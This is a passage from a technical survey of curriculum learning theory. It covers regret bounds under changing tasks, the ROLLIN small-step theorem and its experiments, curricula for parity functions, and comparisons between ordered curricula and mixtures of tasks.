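In the earlier example, the learner keeps walking to the first corner of the grid while the designer fades that corner's reward out and the second corner's in. If the designer instead moves a single reward from the first corner to the second, one square at a time, a little exploration around the usual route is enough for the learner to find the reward again after every move. Both curricula end with the same task but leave different policies, so knowing λ is not enough to predict how well the learner will do.

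Adamczyk and colleagues measure this dependence on the route. They add up the part of the change in return that comes from the reward, once for the actual learner and once for an imaginary learner that always has the best policy for the current task. The imaginary learner's total depends only on the first and last tasks. The difference between the two totals, which they call excess work, depends on the route and vanishes only when λ moves infinitely slowly. On their grid with a reward in two corners, the accumulated loss of return was smaller when the path between two reward settings went around the region where both corners were equally attractive than when the path was straight.

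The formula for excess work assumes that the learner stays close to the best policy throughout. It therefore does not cover a learner that has fallen behind and lost its reward signal, which is the case a designer most needs to avoid.

### Regret against a moving optimum

A large body of theory does deal with changing rewards and environments. It measures performance by dynamic regret, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, defines by comparing the learner with the best policy for each moment in turn. Dynamic regret is the sum of the gaps:

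dynamic regret = g₁ + g₂ + … + g_M over M episodes.

No learner can keep this sum small if the task changes completely in every episode, so the theorems limit the total amount of change. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL*, use a variation budget, Δ. For each pair of successive episodes they find the largest change in any reward at each step of the episode, and add these changes up. They do the same for the transition probabilities. Their method, RestartQ-UCB, keeps a table of optimistic estimates of the value of each action and periodically wipes the table. Up to logarithmic factors, its dynamic regret is at most

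S^(1/3) A^(1/3) Δ^(1/3) H T^(2/3),

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps in an episode and T the total number of steps. Mao and colleagues also proved that no method can improve on this by more than a factor of H^(1/3) in the worst case.

The rate comes from a trade-off between discarding old estimates and relying on them. If the learner wipes its table D times, then, ignoring S, A and H, learning afresh adds regret of about √(T/D) in each period, or √(DT) in total. Relying on outdated estimates adds about ΔT/D. The two amounts are equal when D = Δ^(2/3) T^(1/3), and each is then Δ^(1/3) T^(2/3). For a million steps and a budget Δ of 8, this means 400 restarts and a regret of about 20,000, or 0.02 per step. If Δ stays fixed while training gets eight times as long, the regret per step halves. If the task keeps drifting at a constant rate, Δ grows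 with T and the regret per step need not fall.

These bounds fit curricula poorly, partly because the most gradual curriculum is the hardest to learn under by their measure of change. Suppose a curriculum on the grid moves the goal from one square away to twelve squares away, with episodes of 12 steps. Counting only changes in reward, each move uses 12 units of the budget, because some reward changes by 1 at every step. Eleven moves of one square use 132 units, a single jump to the far corner uses 12, and direct training uses none.

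Worst-case analysis also leaves out the benefit of a curriculum. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2026), in *DARLING*, proved the first lower bounds for tasks that change abruptly at unknown times. With N changes in T episodes, the regret must grow at least as fast as √(NT). In their proof, knowing the best behaviour in one period doesn't help to find the best behaviour in the next. But a curriculum's designer picks tasks so that each one makes the next easier, and restarting would lose that advantage.

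Much of the work in this field also deals with changes that the learner cannot foresee. *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (2021) presented MASTER, a method meant to achieve the best possible rate without knowing how much the task would change. Gerogiannis and colleagues found an error in its proof that they believe cannot be fixed, and calculated that its test for changes would need more than 10¹⁹ episodes before it could trigger. Their replacement spends some episodes on random actions to check whether the task has changed. A scheduler does not need such a test because it makes the changes itself.

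Finally, dynamic regret counts every episode, whereas a curriculum is meant to prepare the learner for the last task. Suppose one learner stays 0.2 behind for 1,000 episodes, so its regret is 200. Another is 0.5 behind for 900 episodes and 0.01 behind for the last 100, so its regret is 451. If both finish on the target task, the second learner performs much better on it despite having more than twice the regret. A learner that practised only a trivial task it had already mastered would have no regret.

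### Scheduling as a control problem

*Learning Curriculum Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives a formulation that does fit curricula. It treats the scheduler as a decision-maker whose problem has the same form as the learner's. The scheduler's state is the learner's current policy, its action is the choice of task, and training on that task moves it to a new state.

If the scheduler makes N choices and only the target task counts, let V_i(θ) be the best expected final return from parameters θ after i choices. Then

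V_N(θ) = J_target(θ), and V_i(θ) = the maximum over λ of the average of V_{i+1}(θ′),

where θ′ is the result of training on task λ from θ. The average is necessary because training is random. In principle these equations determine the best path and the best pacing together, since choosing the same task again simply means staying there longer.

Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026), in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, use this formulation to show that a short-sighted scheduler, which always trains on the task where the learner improves fastest, is the best choice if all tasks matter equally and training on one task neither immediately affects the others nor changes how fast the learner can improve later. A curriculum relies on the last two conditions being false. In the six-action task, mastering the first action raises the success rate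 on the target only from one in a million to one in 100,000. Nearly all the value of that stage comes from making later stages possible, which a short-sighted scheduler doesn't take into account.

The equations are easy to write down but very hard to solve. For a neural network, the state is the full list of weights. *Reinforcement Teaching* (Lewandowski, Muslimani and colleagues, 2022) found this list too large and unstructured for a scheduler to learn from effectively, and instead gave the scheduler a summary of the learner's outputs on a sample of inputs. The weights also may not describe the state completely. Many optimizers keep running averages of past gradients, and two learners with identical weights but different averages will respond differently to the same task.

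Many schedulers receive only the learner's score on each task. If one learner has a success rate of one in a thousand and another has a rate of one in a million, both will probably score zero in 100 attempts. The first is about ready for the task, but the second would need a thousand times as many attempts to get its first reward.

Searching for a good curriculum also takes a lot of compute. In *Teacher-student curriculum learning for reinforcement learning* (Schraner, 2022), each action by the scheduler involves a whole training cycle for the learner. Because training is random, the scheduler may also have to run each curriculum several times to score it. If a good curriculum needed only a tenth as much compute as direct training, trying ten such curricula would use as much compute as direct training.

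Narvekar and colleagues report that finding a curriculum can take longer than learning the target task directly, usually because researchers run a new search for each learner and target. The search can still be worthwhile if many learners use the same curriculum, or if direct training would never succeed. Exact solutions exist only for learners simple enough that a few numbers describe their whole state.

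## What has been proved for small steps between tasks?

A theorist can avoid solving the scheduler's whole control problem by assuming that each task is very close to the one before. *Understanding the Complexity Gains of Single-Task RL with a Curriculum* (Li, Zhai, Ma and Levine, 2023) makes this assumption and proves that a learner can follow a path of K tasks to the target in about K × S updates, where S is the number of states. The paper compares this with a guarantee for direct training that is exponential in S.

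In their setting, only the reward changes between tasks. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and when the task parameter λ (ω in their notation) moves by Δλ, no reward changes by more than L‖Δλ‖, for some constant L. The policy is a table with one adjustable number for each action in each state. The return includes a bonus for randomness with temperature α, like the one Adamczyk and colleagues used.

### Starting where the last policy went

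Their algorithm, ROLLIN, does the following for each new task.

1. The learner starts with the policy it learned on the previous task.
2. A share β of its episodes begin in states that the previous policy visits. The rest begin from the usual starting distribution, ρ.
3. The learner trains by policy gradient until it is close to the best policy, and then moves to the next task.

If d_{k−1}(s) is the share of (discounted) time that the previous policy spends in state s, the starting distribution for task k is

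μ_k = β d_{k−1} + (1 − β) ρ.

To draw a start from d_{k−1}, the program runs the old policy for a random number of steps and begins the new episode in the state it reaches. On the grid, a learner that can already walk to a goal nine squares away would begin many episodes partway there or at the old goal. From there, a goal one square further is easy to find.

### What a small change in reward can cost

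Suppose no reward changes by more than ε. The return of any fixed policy then changes by at most

ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ).

The best possible return also changes by at most ε/(1 − γ), since each policy's return moves by no more than that. The gap between the two can therefore grow by at most twice this amount. With ε = L‖Δλ‖,

new gap ≤ old gap + 2L‖Δλ‖/(1 − γ).

This gives a value for δ, the amount each change of task adds to the gap. The randomness bonus doesn't affect the argument because it depends on the policy, not on λ.

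Li, Zhai and colleagues prove a looser version. They show that the old best policy loses at most

2L‖Δλ‖/(1 − γ)²

on the new task. Their derivation follows the best policy instead of the return. A change of ε in the reward changes the value of each action by at most ε/(1 − γ). With the bonus, the best policy chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(value/α), so the logarithm of each probability changes by at most 2ε/(α(1 − γ)). The old policy's loss is α/(1 − γ) times the average difference between the old and new log-probabilities. Multiplying the two cancels α and gives the bound.

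For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.001, the short argument bounds the loss by 0.02 and the longer one by 0.2, where returns run from 0 to 10 excluding the bonus. The longer argument also shows that no action's probability under the best policy changes by more than ε/(α(1 − γ)), whereas the best policy can change abruptly without the bonus.

### Staying in the fast phase

The step size comes from a theorem about policy gradients on a single task. In *Beyond Exact Gradients*, Ding, Zhang and Lavaei (2021) studied a learner that estimates its gradients from sampled episodes. When some action probabilities are close to zero, the return hardly changes with θ, and noise in the estimates can be much larger than the gradient. Their algorithm therefore starts with a slow phase that uses very large batches. Once the gap falls below a threshold ε₀, the return curves enough around the best policy for small batches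 to work.

Li, Zhai and colleagues calculated how the two phases depend on S. The slow phase has a bound of S^(2S³) updates, each using S^(2S³) samples. The fast phase needs about S updates, each using S⁵ samples. A curriculum can skip the slow phase if every task begins with a gap below ε₀. When all states are equally likely starting points, ε₀ shrinks as S^(−2), so the steps in λ must shrink as S^(−2) too.

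In the proof, the learner trains on each task until its gap is below ε₀/2. Changing the task adds at most ε₀/2, so the next task starts with a gap below ε₀. If the first task starts in the fast phase, all the later ones therefore do too. The theorem then gives KS updates for K tasks, with about S³ samples per update, ignoring logarithms and everything that doesn't depend on S.

The drop from S⁵ samples to S³ comes from the new starting distribution, but the proof seems to overstate the reduction by a factor of S. The proof uses the largest ratio between how often the best policy visits a state and how often episodes start there. It takes this ratio to be of order 1/S, but the ratio cannot be below 1 because both sets of frequencies add up to 1. Starting from the old policy's states can cut the ratio from S to a constant, which supports S⁴ samples per update. This is still polynomial, so the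 main conclusion holds.

### How many tasks?

The number of tasks, K, also depends on S. If the path has length 1 and each step has length 1/S², then K = S². The learner needs about S³ updates in all, and S⁶ samples by the theorem as stated (S⁷ with the correction). On a 12-by-12 grid, S = 144, which gives about 21,000 tasks, 3 million updates and 9 trillion samples. The corresponding bound on updates for direct training has about 13 million digits.

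These figures leave out the constants, one of which greatly increases the number of tasks needed. The threshold ε₀ contains the factor exp(−4/((1 − γ)α)), which is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ when γ = 0.9 and α = 1, a strong bonus for randomness. The same 144-state grid with L = 1 would then need more than 10²⁴ tasks, even using the tighter inequality, and a weaker bonus would require still more. The theorem describes how the requirements grow with S, but nobody could use it to set an actual pace.

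The theorem's condition also excludes the simplest curriculum on a grid, which moves a reward of 1 from one square to the next. Each move changes two rewards by 1, and a grid has no smaller move. With γ = 0.9, the inequality allows a loss of 20 (or 200 in the published version), though no policy can earn more than 10. To meet the condition, a designer would have to replace each move with thousands of steps that lower the reward on one square while raising it on the next.

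### What the learner gets for free

The theorem requires a first task on which the learner is already near-optimal. Li, Zhai and colleagues reasonably suggest placing the goal at the starting position, or setting a walking robot's target speed to zero. The designer must also supply the path of tasks that follows, and the theorem doesn't show how to find one.

The theorem assumes the learner nearly solves each task before moving on. This condition is sufficient, but the theorem doesn't show that moving on sooner would be slower, so we can infer little from it about the best pace.

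The assumption about starting states matters more, because it removes much of the difficulty that curricula are meant to overcome. Every state must have some chance of being the start, and the S^(−2) step size depends on all of them being equally likely. In the six-action task, if episodes began at a random point in the sequence, one in six would have a single action left. The learner could then work backwards from the last action without a curriculum, as it can with hints of random length.

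### Is direct training really that slow?

An exponential upper bound doesn't show that direct training takes exponentially long. Ding and colleagues write that their bounds "may not be tight in general". Proving a gain from the curriculum requires a lower bound on how long direct training takes.

Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, provide one for the same kind of policy table. They constructed an environment with at most three actions per state in which policy gradient needs at least about

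(1/η) S^(2^(c/(1−γ)))

updates to bring the average gap down to 0.07, where η is the step size and c is a constant. This holds even with exact gradients, an initial policy that chooses all actions equally often, and episodes that start in every state equally often. Rare rewards and noise are therefore not to blame.

The important states form a chain. In each, the right action becomes beneficial only after the learner has mastered the state two places earlier. Until then, training keeps lowering that action's probability, and the longer this lasts, the longer the probability takes to recover. The time to learn a state is at least roughly the time for the state two places earlier, raised to the power 1.5. Ignoring constants, if one state takes 1,000 updates, the states two, four and six places later take at least about 32,000, 5.6 million and 13 billion. Here a single fixed reward makes the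 right action improbable, as training on an earlier reward did in the previous section.

This makes it more plausible that direct training is slow, but it doesn't prove that ROLLIN is faster. The lower bound applies to the return without a bonus for randomness, and Li, Wei and colleagues left the case with the bonus open. For a fixed γ, their bound is S raised to a possibly huge power, whereas the upper bound for direct training is exponential in S. They also didn't examine whether a curriculum would help in their environment. Neither paper gives an example where direct training provably takes exponential time and ROLLIN takes polynomial time.

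*Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent* (2025) gives a simpler lower bound for a setting where rewards are rare. The learner always starts at the top of a binary tree of depth H and descends, and only the leftmost leaf gives a reward. A random policy needs 2^H attempts on average to reach it. For H = 20, that is about a million attempts in a tree with about two million states. The number of attempts is exponential in the depth but only proportional to the number of states S, far below the S⁶ samples that ROLLIN's theorem allows for.

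The exponential bound applies to one plain learning rule, and a curriculum is one of several ways to avoid it. Changing the learning method may also be enough. Li, Wei and colleagues point out that natural policy gradient, which rescales each update and underlies the widely used methods PPO and TRPO, has a guarantee that doesn't depend on the number of states when gradients are exact. Li, Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that earlier methods with exploration bonuses also reach polynomial guarantees.

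### Four rooms and seventeen goals

Li, Zhai and colleagues first tested ROLLIN on a 12-by-12 grid divided into four rooms. The learner could move in four directions or collect a reward, and the researchers added 100 useless actions to make exploration harder. A sequence of 17 goals led from the starting corner to a distant square. The learner moved on to the next goal once its success rate passed 50%. In the "easy" version, the reward fell by 10% with each step away from the goal and vanished beyond five steps. In the "hard" version, it halved with each step and vanished beyond four.

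The table shows the share of the path that learners had covered after 50,000 updates, each using 2,000 episodes. Both groups followed the curriculum, but only one group began episodes from states the old policy had visited.

| Reward | Temperature α | Curriculum only | With ROLLIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.01 | 50% | 56% |
| Hard | 0.001 | 86% | 100% |
| Easy | 0.01 | 94% | 100% |
| Easy | 0.001 | 100% | 100% |

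The new starting states helped, but the experiment did not compare the curriculum with direct training. It was also well outside the theorem's conditions, although the paper presents it as the exact theoretical setting. The learner always started in the same corner and moved on from each goal at a 50% success rate. Moving the goal one square changed some rewards by at least 0.5, which is about 10,000 times larger than 1/S² (about 0.00005). The curriculum still worked, which suggests the theorem is very pessimistic.

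These results are for β = 0.75. In the easy version with α = 0.01, this value raised the final return from 4.1 to 7.4, but β = 0.3 lowered it to 1.0.

### An ant in a maze

For harder problems, Li, Zhai and colleagues combined the idea with soft actor-critic, a method that trains neural networks with a bonus for randomness. The main policy runs towards the previous goal for a random number of steps, then a second policy takes over and explores for the current goal. The main policy learns from both policies' data.

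They used it to steer a simulated four-legged "ant" through a maze along a hand-made path of goals. The ant moved to the next goal when it could stay on the current one for about 200 of an episode's 500 steps. The goals were either 1/24 or 1/12 of the path apart. The table shows the fraction of the path covered after 3 million steps, with β = 0.1 and training that favoured recent experience. Goal relabelling treats places the ant happened to reach as if they had been its goals. The Go-Explore variant adds random movement once the ant reaches its current goal.

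| Method | 1/24, curriculum only | 1/24, ROLLIN | 1/12, curriculum only | 1/12, ROLLIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| Goal relabelling | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Go-Explore | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.43 |

For the plain method, halving the step size mattered more than adding ROLLIN. With an intermediate step of 1/18 and no ROLLIN, it covered 0.68 of the path, between the results for the small and large steps. With relabelling, the step size made little difference, presumably because the ant learned something even from episodes in which it missed the goal. Small steps were not enough when training drew on all past experience equally. The plain method then covered only 0.40 of the path with small steps and 0.36 with large ones. Li, Zhai and colleagues left out direct training here because the ant cannot reach the final goal without a curriculum.

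### Walking faster

In the last set of experiments, four simulated robots learned to move at a target speed that rose in ten stages. This time Li, Zhai and colleagues also trained the robots directly at the final speed. The table shows average returns after a million steps, with standard errors between 89 and 238.

| Robot | Direct training | Curriculum only | With ROLLIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 4,212 | 4,032 | 4,129 |
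| Hopper | 3,073 | 3,386 | 3,422 |
| Humanoid | 2,764 | 3,017 | 3,174 |
| Ant | 4,278 | 4,249 | 4,473 |

Direct training did best on the walker and matched the plain curriculum on the ant. The gains on the hopper and humanoid are hard to interpret, because the returns come from the last 50,000 steps of training, when those learners hadn't reached the final speed. The humanoid was about two thirds of the way to it. Its average speed was 0.37 with direct training, 0.39 with the curriculum and 0.46 with ROLLIN, and these differences are about the size of the errors.

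The small gains make sense because these robots earn some reward even when they move at the wrong speed, so direct training provides useful feedback from the start, unlike in the maze.

### Loosening the assumptions

Later theorems drop some of ROLLIN's requirements but usually add others. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) lets the learner finish early tasks with larger errors than later ones. The permitted error shrinks by a constant factor at each stage, so with a factor of 2 and five stages, the first stage can end with 16 times the error of the last. The theorem assumes that a well-designed curriculum follows this pattern, and the designer still has to find tasks that fit it.

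Tzannetos, Kamalaruban and Singla (2024), in *Proximal Curriculum with Task Correlations for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, do without a given path. Their scheduler compares gradients. If g(λ) is the gradient of the return on task λ, a small update on that task improves the target task by about

η ⟨g(λ), g(target)⟩.

This product is large when both gradients are long and point in similar directions. The scheduler picks the task that maximizes it. They prove that REINFORCE then reaches a gap of ε in a number of steps proportional to log(1/ε), so reducing the gap from 0.1 to 0.01 takes about as many steps as reducing it from 1 to 0.1.

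The proof assumes a set of tasks rich enough that one of them always gives sufficient improvement. This is close to assuming that each update removes a constant fraction of the gap, and that assumption fails under sparse reward. The scheduler also needs the target's gradient, but any estimate of it from the learner's own attempts stays at zero until the learner first succeeds on the target, which is the wait the curriculum was meant to avoid.

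*Sample Efficient Myopic Exploration Through Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proves a result that doesn't require the tasks to be in any order. If the tasks are diverse enough and the learner shares its policies among them, it can explore efficiently just by taking an occasional random action. This way of exploring is generally inefficient on a single hard task.

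## Must tasks come in order, or will a mixture do?

Mixture training uses tasks of every difficulty at once, in fixed proportions, so the designer never has to decide when to move on. In the six-action task, the waits for a first reward in each of the six stages added up to about 60 attempts under the curriculum. If the scheduler instead picks one of the six stages at random for every attempt, each stage comes up a sixth as often, and the waits add up to about 360 attempts. This is six times slower than the curriculum, but direct training takes a million attempts.

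By this reasoning, including easy tasks matters far more than putting tasks in order. But this assumes that easy tasks make up a fair share of the mixture. The strongest theoretical results in favour of order come from mixtures where they make up only a small share.

### Finding the secret bits

These results concern parity functions. A parity function takes a string of d bits, each +1 or −1, and multiplies together the k bits in certain secret positions. The learner sees strings with their outputs and has to work out the function.

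When every bit is equally likely to be +1 or −1, this is very hard for gradient methods. A learner that knows all but one of the secret positions still can't predict the output better than chance, so a nearly right guess scores no better than a wrong one. The learner may have to search through every possible set of positions, and there are about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to choose 20 positions out of 100.

Cornacchia and Mossel (2023), in *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities*, made the task easier by starting with strings in which most bits are +1. If the average value of a bit is μ, the covariance between a secret bit and the output is

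μ^(k−1) − μ^(k+1),

and for every other bit it is zero. With balanced bits, μ is zero and the secret bits don't stand out. With k = 20 and 39 bits in 40 equal to +1, μ is 0.95 and the covariance is 0.037. A few thousand examples are then enough to pick out the secret bits.

A network trained only on such strings still fails on balanced ones, which have similar numbers of +1s and −1s, because it has seen almost none of them. The curriculum therefore has a second stage of balanced strings. Cornacchia and Mossel proved that, with a loss function chosen to suit the analysis, the two stages together take about d³k⁸ computations. Gradient methods of limited precision that train only on balanced strings need at least d raised to a power that grows in proportion to k.

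In an experiment with 20 secret bits out of 100, a small network learned the function in 16,000 epochs with the curriculum but was still at chance after 25,000 without it. The error on balanced strings stayed at 50% throughout the first stage and fell only after the switch. A scheduler that relied on the target-task score could not have detected that the first stage was working.

The first stage can also be too easy. With 10 secret bits out of 100, training took more than 100,000 steps both when the first-stage strings were close to balanced and when 99.9% of their bits were +1. In the second case, nine strings in ten consist entirely of +1s, so the learner cannot use them to tell which bits matter.

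### Stages that miss part of the task

Cornacchia and Mossel also constructed functions on which curricula like this fail. Suppose a string has 1,000 bits. If at most 375 of them are +1, the output is the parity of the bits in one secret set, and otherwise it is the parity of the bits in a different set. In the first stage, about 250 bits are +1, and practically never more than 375, so the learner finds the first set. The second stage uses balanced strings, which have about 500 +1s, so the learner has to find the other set from scratch.

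Adding a stage with 40% +1s would reveal the second set, but that curriculum would fail too if the threshold moved from 375 to 450. For any fixed number of stages that approach balance from below, some threshold lies between the last easy stage and the balanced strings. Cornacchia and Mossel proved that with such a threshold, noisy gradient descent fails in any polynomial number of steps, provided the second secret set grows with the length of the string.

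They call these functions Hamming mixtures, after the Hamming weight, which here is the number of +1s. The name is unrelated to mixture training. They conjecture that a curriculum changing the proportion of +1s continuously would succeed, because it would pass through the strings that the stages skip. A mixture covering every proportion would also include those strings.

### The same examples in a different order

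Cornacchia and Mossel's curriculum used easy strings that were absent from direct training, so their result doesn't separate the effect of order from the effect of easier data. *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi, 2023) compares two learners that have the same dataset. A small share ρ of its strings are sparse (few −1s), and the rest are balanced. One learner trains on the sparse strings first and then on the whole dataset, while the other samples from the whole dataset throughout.

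With the sparse strings first, a two-layer network learns any parity of a fixed number of bits in about d steps. For the mixture, Abbe and colleagues analysed noisy gradient descent, which clips each gradient to a range A and adds random noise of size τ. After T steps, the accuracy is at most

1/2 + (TPA/τ) · √( 1/(d choose k) + c ρ²μ^(4k) + 1/B ),

where P is the number of weights in the network, B is the batch size and c depends only on k.

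The theorem's conditions follow from this formula. The curriculum succeeds with T, P and A/τ all about d, which makes the factor before the root about d³. To keep the mixture near chance, every term under the root must be well below 1/d⁶. So ρ must be well below 1/d³, each batch must hold well over d⁶ strings, and k must be more than 6. Abbe and colleagues state the result for k ≥ 6, but at k = 6 the first term seems too large. For strings of 100 bits, fewer than one string in a million can be sparse, and each batch must hold more than a trillion strings.

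Ordinary training is very different from this, and Abbe and colleagues could not prove that gradient descent without the added noise would fail on the mixture. Most other proofs in this area have similar restrictions. *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) notes that they rely on tailored data, specialised networks or non-standard training methods.

The experiments suggest that the effect also holds outside the theorem's conditions. Abbe and colleagues trained an ordinary network on a five-bit parity over 100 bits, in batches of 64, with an average of one −1 in each sparse string. The curriculum took the same number of steps regardless of ρ, while the mixture took more steps as ρ fell. At ρ = 0.01, more than half of the mixture's batches contain no sparse string. But when half of the strings were sparse, the curriculum was slower than the mixture.

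The curriculum also hardly helped the network learn the sum of a two-bit parity and a six-bit parity. With another sum of two parities, it helped the network learn only the shorter parity.

So the mixture fails when easy examples are so rare that the gradient from the hard ones overwhelms theirs. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) supports this reading. A standard network still learned parities when trained on an equal mixture of all the curriculum's stages instead of on each stage in turn. An equal mixture, with added hints about the length of the answer, also taught a model to simulate simple state machines. When the model wrote out its steps in full, it handled unfamiliar inputs better after the mixture than after the curriculum.

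### Borrowing policies from other tasks

In reinforcement learning, a mixture of tasks also has to get the learner to the rewards, and Xu and colleagues proved that it can. In each round of their method, the program runs one episode on every task. In each episode, it follows the current policy for a task picked at random, with occasional random actions. It then computes a new policy for each task from all the episodes run on that task so far.

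Their main example is a hallway with a goal on every square and one task per goal. Suppose the learner has learned a policy that reaches square 19. It can reach square 20 by following that policy for 19 steps and then taking a random step forward. If it acts at random with probability 1/(h + 1) at step h, it completes the first 19 steps without a random action in one episode out of 20. It then steps forward by chance one time in 42. The probability of reaching the new goal is therefore about 1 in 840.

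If a curriculum takes 20 goals in order, the expected waits add up to about 6,200 episodes. The mixture spends only one episode in 20 on the right task, and follows the right policy in only one in 20 of those, so it could need 400 times as many episodes, or about 2.5 million. That is more than direct training needs, because a learner choosing moves at random goes straight forward for 20 squares about once in a million episodes. With 40 goals, the curriculum needs about 46,000 episodes, the mixture could need about 73 million, and direct training needs about a trillion.

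Xu and colleagues make the same argument in general. If a curriculum of M tasks needs C episodes when the learner explores each task with the policy from the task before, their method needs at most about M²C episodes. The mixture keeps the exponential gain from dividing a task into stages, but the extra factor of M², which comes from not knowing the order, can be large.

The argument about M² is informal. The formal theorem requires the set of tasks to be diverse, which means that whenever the policy for some task is still poor, the current mix of policies explores at least one task well enough to improve that task's policy. A set with no tasks between the easy and the hard ones would not meet this condition.

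Suitable intermediate tasks always exist if actions have predictable effects and only one final state earns a reward. Xu and colleagues prove that in this setting, with A actions and episodes of H steps, a sequence of H tasks lets the learner succeed in about AH² episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors. However, their construction places the tasks' goals along the best route, so the designer would already have to know the solution.

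In a separate experiment, Xu and colleagues trained simulated two-legged walkers to cross stumps and then tested them on 121 courses. Walkers trained on medium stumps mastered 42 courses on average, compared with 28 for those trained on low stumps and 12 for those trained on high ones. They did not compare any of these with training on a mixture of all heights.

### A mixture that produces its own order

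Xu and colleagues' method keeps a separate policy for each task, but a language model usually has one policy for all its problems. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analyses mixture training for a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

Each of their problems gives a starting state and a list of L operations, each of which turns one state into another. The model has to carry out the operations in the right order, and gets a reward only if the final state is correct. It can already apply a single operation, but has to learn which one to apply at each step by putting more of its attention weight on the right item in the list.

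Let Δ be the probability of a correct step, minus the small probability of any particular irrelevant one. Apart from lucky guesses, the model solves a problem of length L with probability Δ^L, and the gradient from such problems is proportional to

Δ^L (1 − Δ).

This is close to zero both when the model nearly always fails at a given length and when it has mastered that length. With Δ = 0.8, the factor Δ^L is 0.33 for five steps and 0.00004 for 45. In practice the difference is even larger, because Δ is lower on longer problems, where the model's attention spreads over more operations.

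At first, nearly all the gradient comes from the shortest problems. Learning them strengthens the model's attention to the right operation in problems of every length, and eventually it begins to earn rewards on the next length. Huang and colleagues call this an implicit curriculum.

The speed of the process depends on R, the ratio between neighbouring lengths. The mixture contains equal shares of problems of lengths L₁, RL₁, R²L₁ and so on. Longer problems take over as the main source of gradient when

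(Δ on the longer problems)^(longer length) ≈ 1 − Δ on the shorter problems.

With a moderate R, this happens while the model still makes some mistakes on the shorter problems, so both lengths contribute and progress is smooth. With a large R, the model has to become almost perfect on the shorter problems before it gets any reward on the longer ones. By then the shorter problems produce hardly any gradient either, so training plateaus for a long time.

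Huang and colleagues measure the plateau from 99% success on one length to 1% on the next. If d is the number of states and C is the shortest length in the mixture, the plateau for a moderate R is at most proportional to

d^(CR/(C+R) − 1),

ignoring logarithms. When R is very large, the exponent becomes C − 1. Taking d = 100 and C = 4 as an illustration, the factor is about 5 for R = 2, 27 for R = 3, 1,200 for R = 7 and a million for a very large R. A smaller R means more lengths in the mixture, but their number grows only logarithmically. Once the model solves 1% of the problems at a new length, it soon masters them.

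A curriculum can do worse than a mixture here. If a scheduler dropped the short problems at 99% success and moved on to much longer ones, the model would get almost no gradient from either. In the mixture, the short problems keep sharpening the model's attention, though slowly, until the longer ones become learnable.

Huang and colleagues tested this with 96 states. Training on a single length worked for 5 steps but not for 15 or 45. With a mixture of all three lengths (R = 3), the model moved from one to the next with only short plateaus. With a mixture of lengths 5 and 35 (R = 7), success on the longer problems stayed near zero for the whole run.

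They then trained two language models to multiply N-digit numbers, rewarding only exact answers. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct passed 90% accuracy within 100 updates when trained only on three-digit or only on four-digit problems, but it learned nothing in 1,000 updates when trained only on five-digit problems. The larger Qwen3-4B-Base could learn from four-, five- or six-digit problems alone. The table shows the mixtures they compared.

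| Model | Small gaps (digits) | Large gaps (digits) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 3, 6, 9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 4, 6, 10 | 4, 10, 18 |

With small gaps between lengths, accuracy on each length rose sharply soon after the previous length had improved, and the models made some progress even on the longest. With large gaps, accuracy on the second length improved only after a long plateau, and accuracy on the longest stayed at zero.

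Huang and colleagues did not run a scheduled curriculum on the same problems, so we don't know whether it would have been faster. Their theory varies only the length of a problem, but a hard problem may instead require a skill that the model can't learn from the easier problems in the mixture because none of them use it.

### Order and mixture under equal conditions

In *Curriculum Learning as Transport*, Shin and Alvarez-Melis (2026) directly compared curricula with mixtures. They used supervised learning, so rare rewards play no part in the results. Their 12 tasks include computing parities, reversing a sequence, completing brackets and scheduling jobs. Each task can be made harder in several ways, such as using longer sequences or a larger alphabet, which gave 33 scales of difficulty with four or five levels each. Most of the networks were small transformers trained from scratch.

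For every scale they set a small, a medium and a large training budget, corresponding to early, middle and late points in learning on the equal mixture. For sequence reversal, the budgets were 600, 700 and 800 steps. They then compared the equal mixture with two curricula that start with mostly easy examples and end with mostly hard ones. The "linear" curriculum fades out the mostly easy mix while fading in the mostly hard one. The "Wasserstein" curriculum shifts the emphasis gradually through the levels in between. The table gives the average accuracy on the hardest level, with the average over all levels in brackets.

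| Budget | Equal mixture | Linear | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 39.9 (56.6) | 46.4 (55.4) | 46.3 (56.6) |
| Medium | 66.1 (79.2) | 72.6 (78.8) | 72.1 (79.7) |
| Large | 86.0 (92.7) | 89.6 (92.9) | 89.7 (93.2) |

The curricula clearly helped on the hardest level but barely changed the overall average. At the small budget, the equal mixture had the best overall accuracy on 13 of the 33 scales, as many as the Wasserstein curriculum did.

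A curriculum also changes how many examples the learner sees from each level, and the Wasserstein curriculum uses more from the middle levels. Shin and Alvarez-Melis therefore tested a mixture with the same total share of each level, but in constant proportions throughout training. It reached similar overall accuracy, but without the curriculum's gains on the hardest level. They also ran the curriculum in reverse with the same totals. On the hardest level, the forward order beat the reverse in 92 of 99 comparisons (33 scales at three budgets).

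These comparisons show that order matters, but part of the forward curriculum's advantage may come from what the network was trained on last. The test uses hard examples, and the forward curriculum ends with hard examples while the reverse one ends with easy examples.

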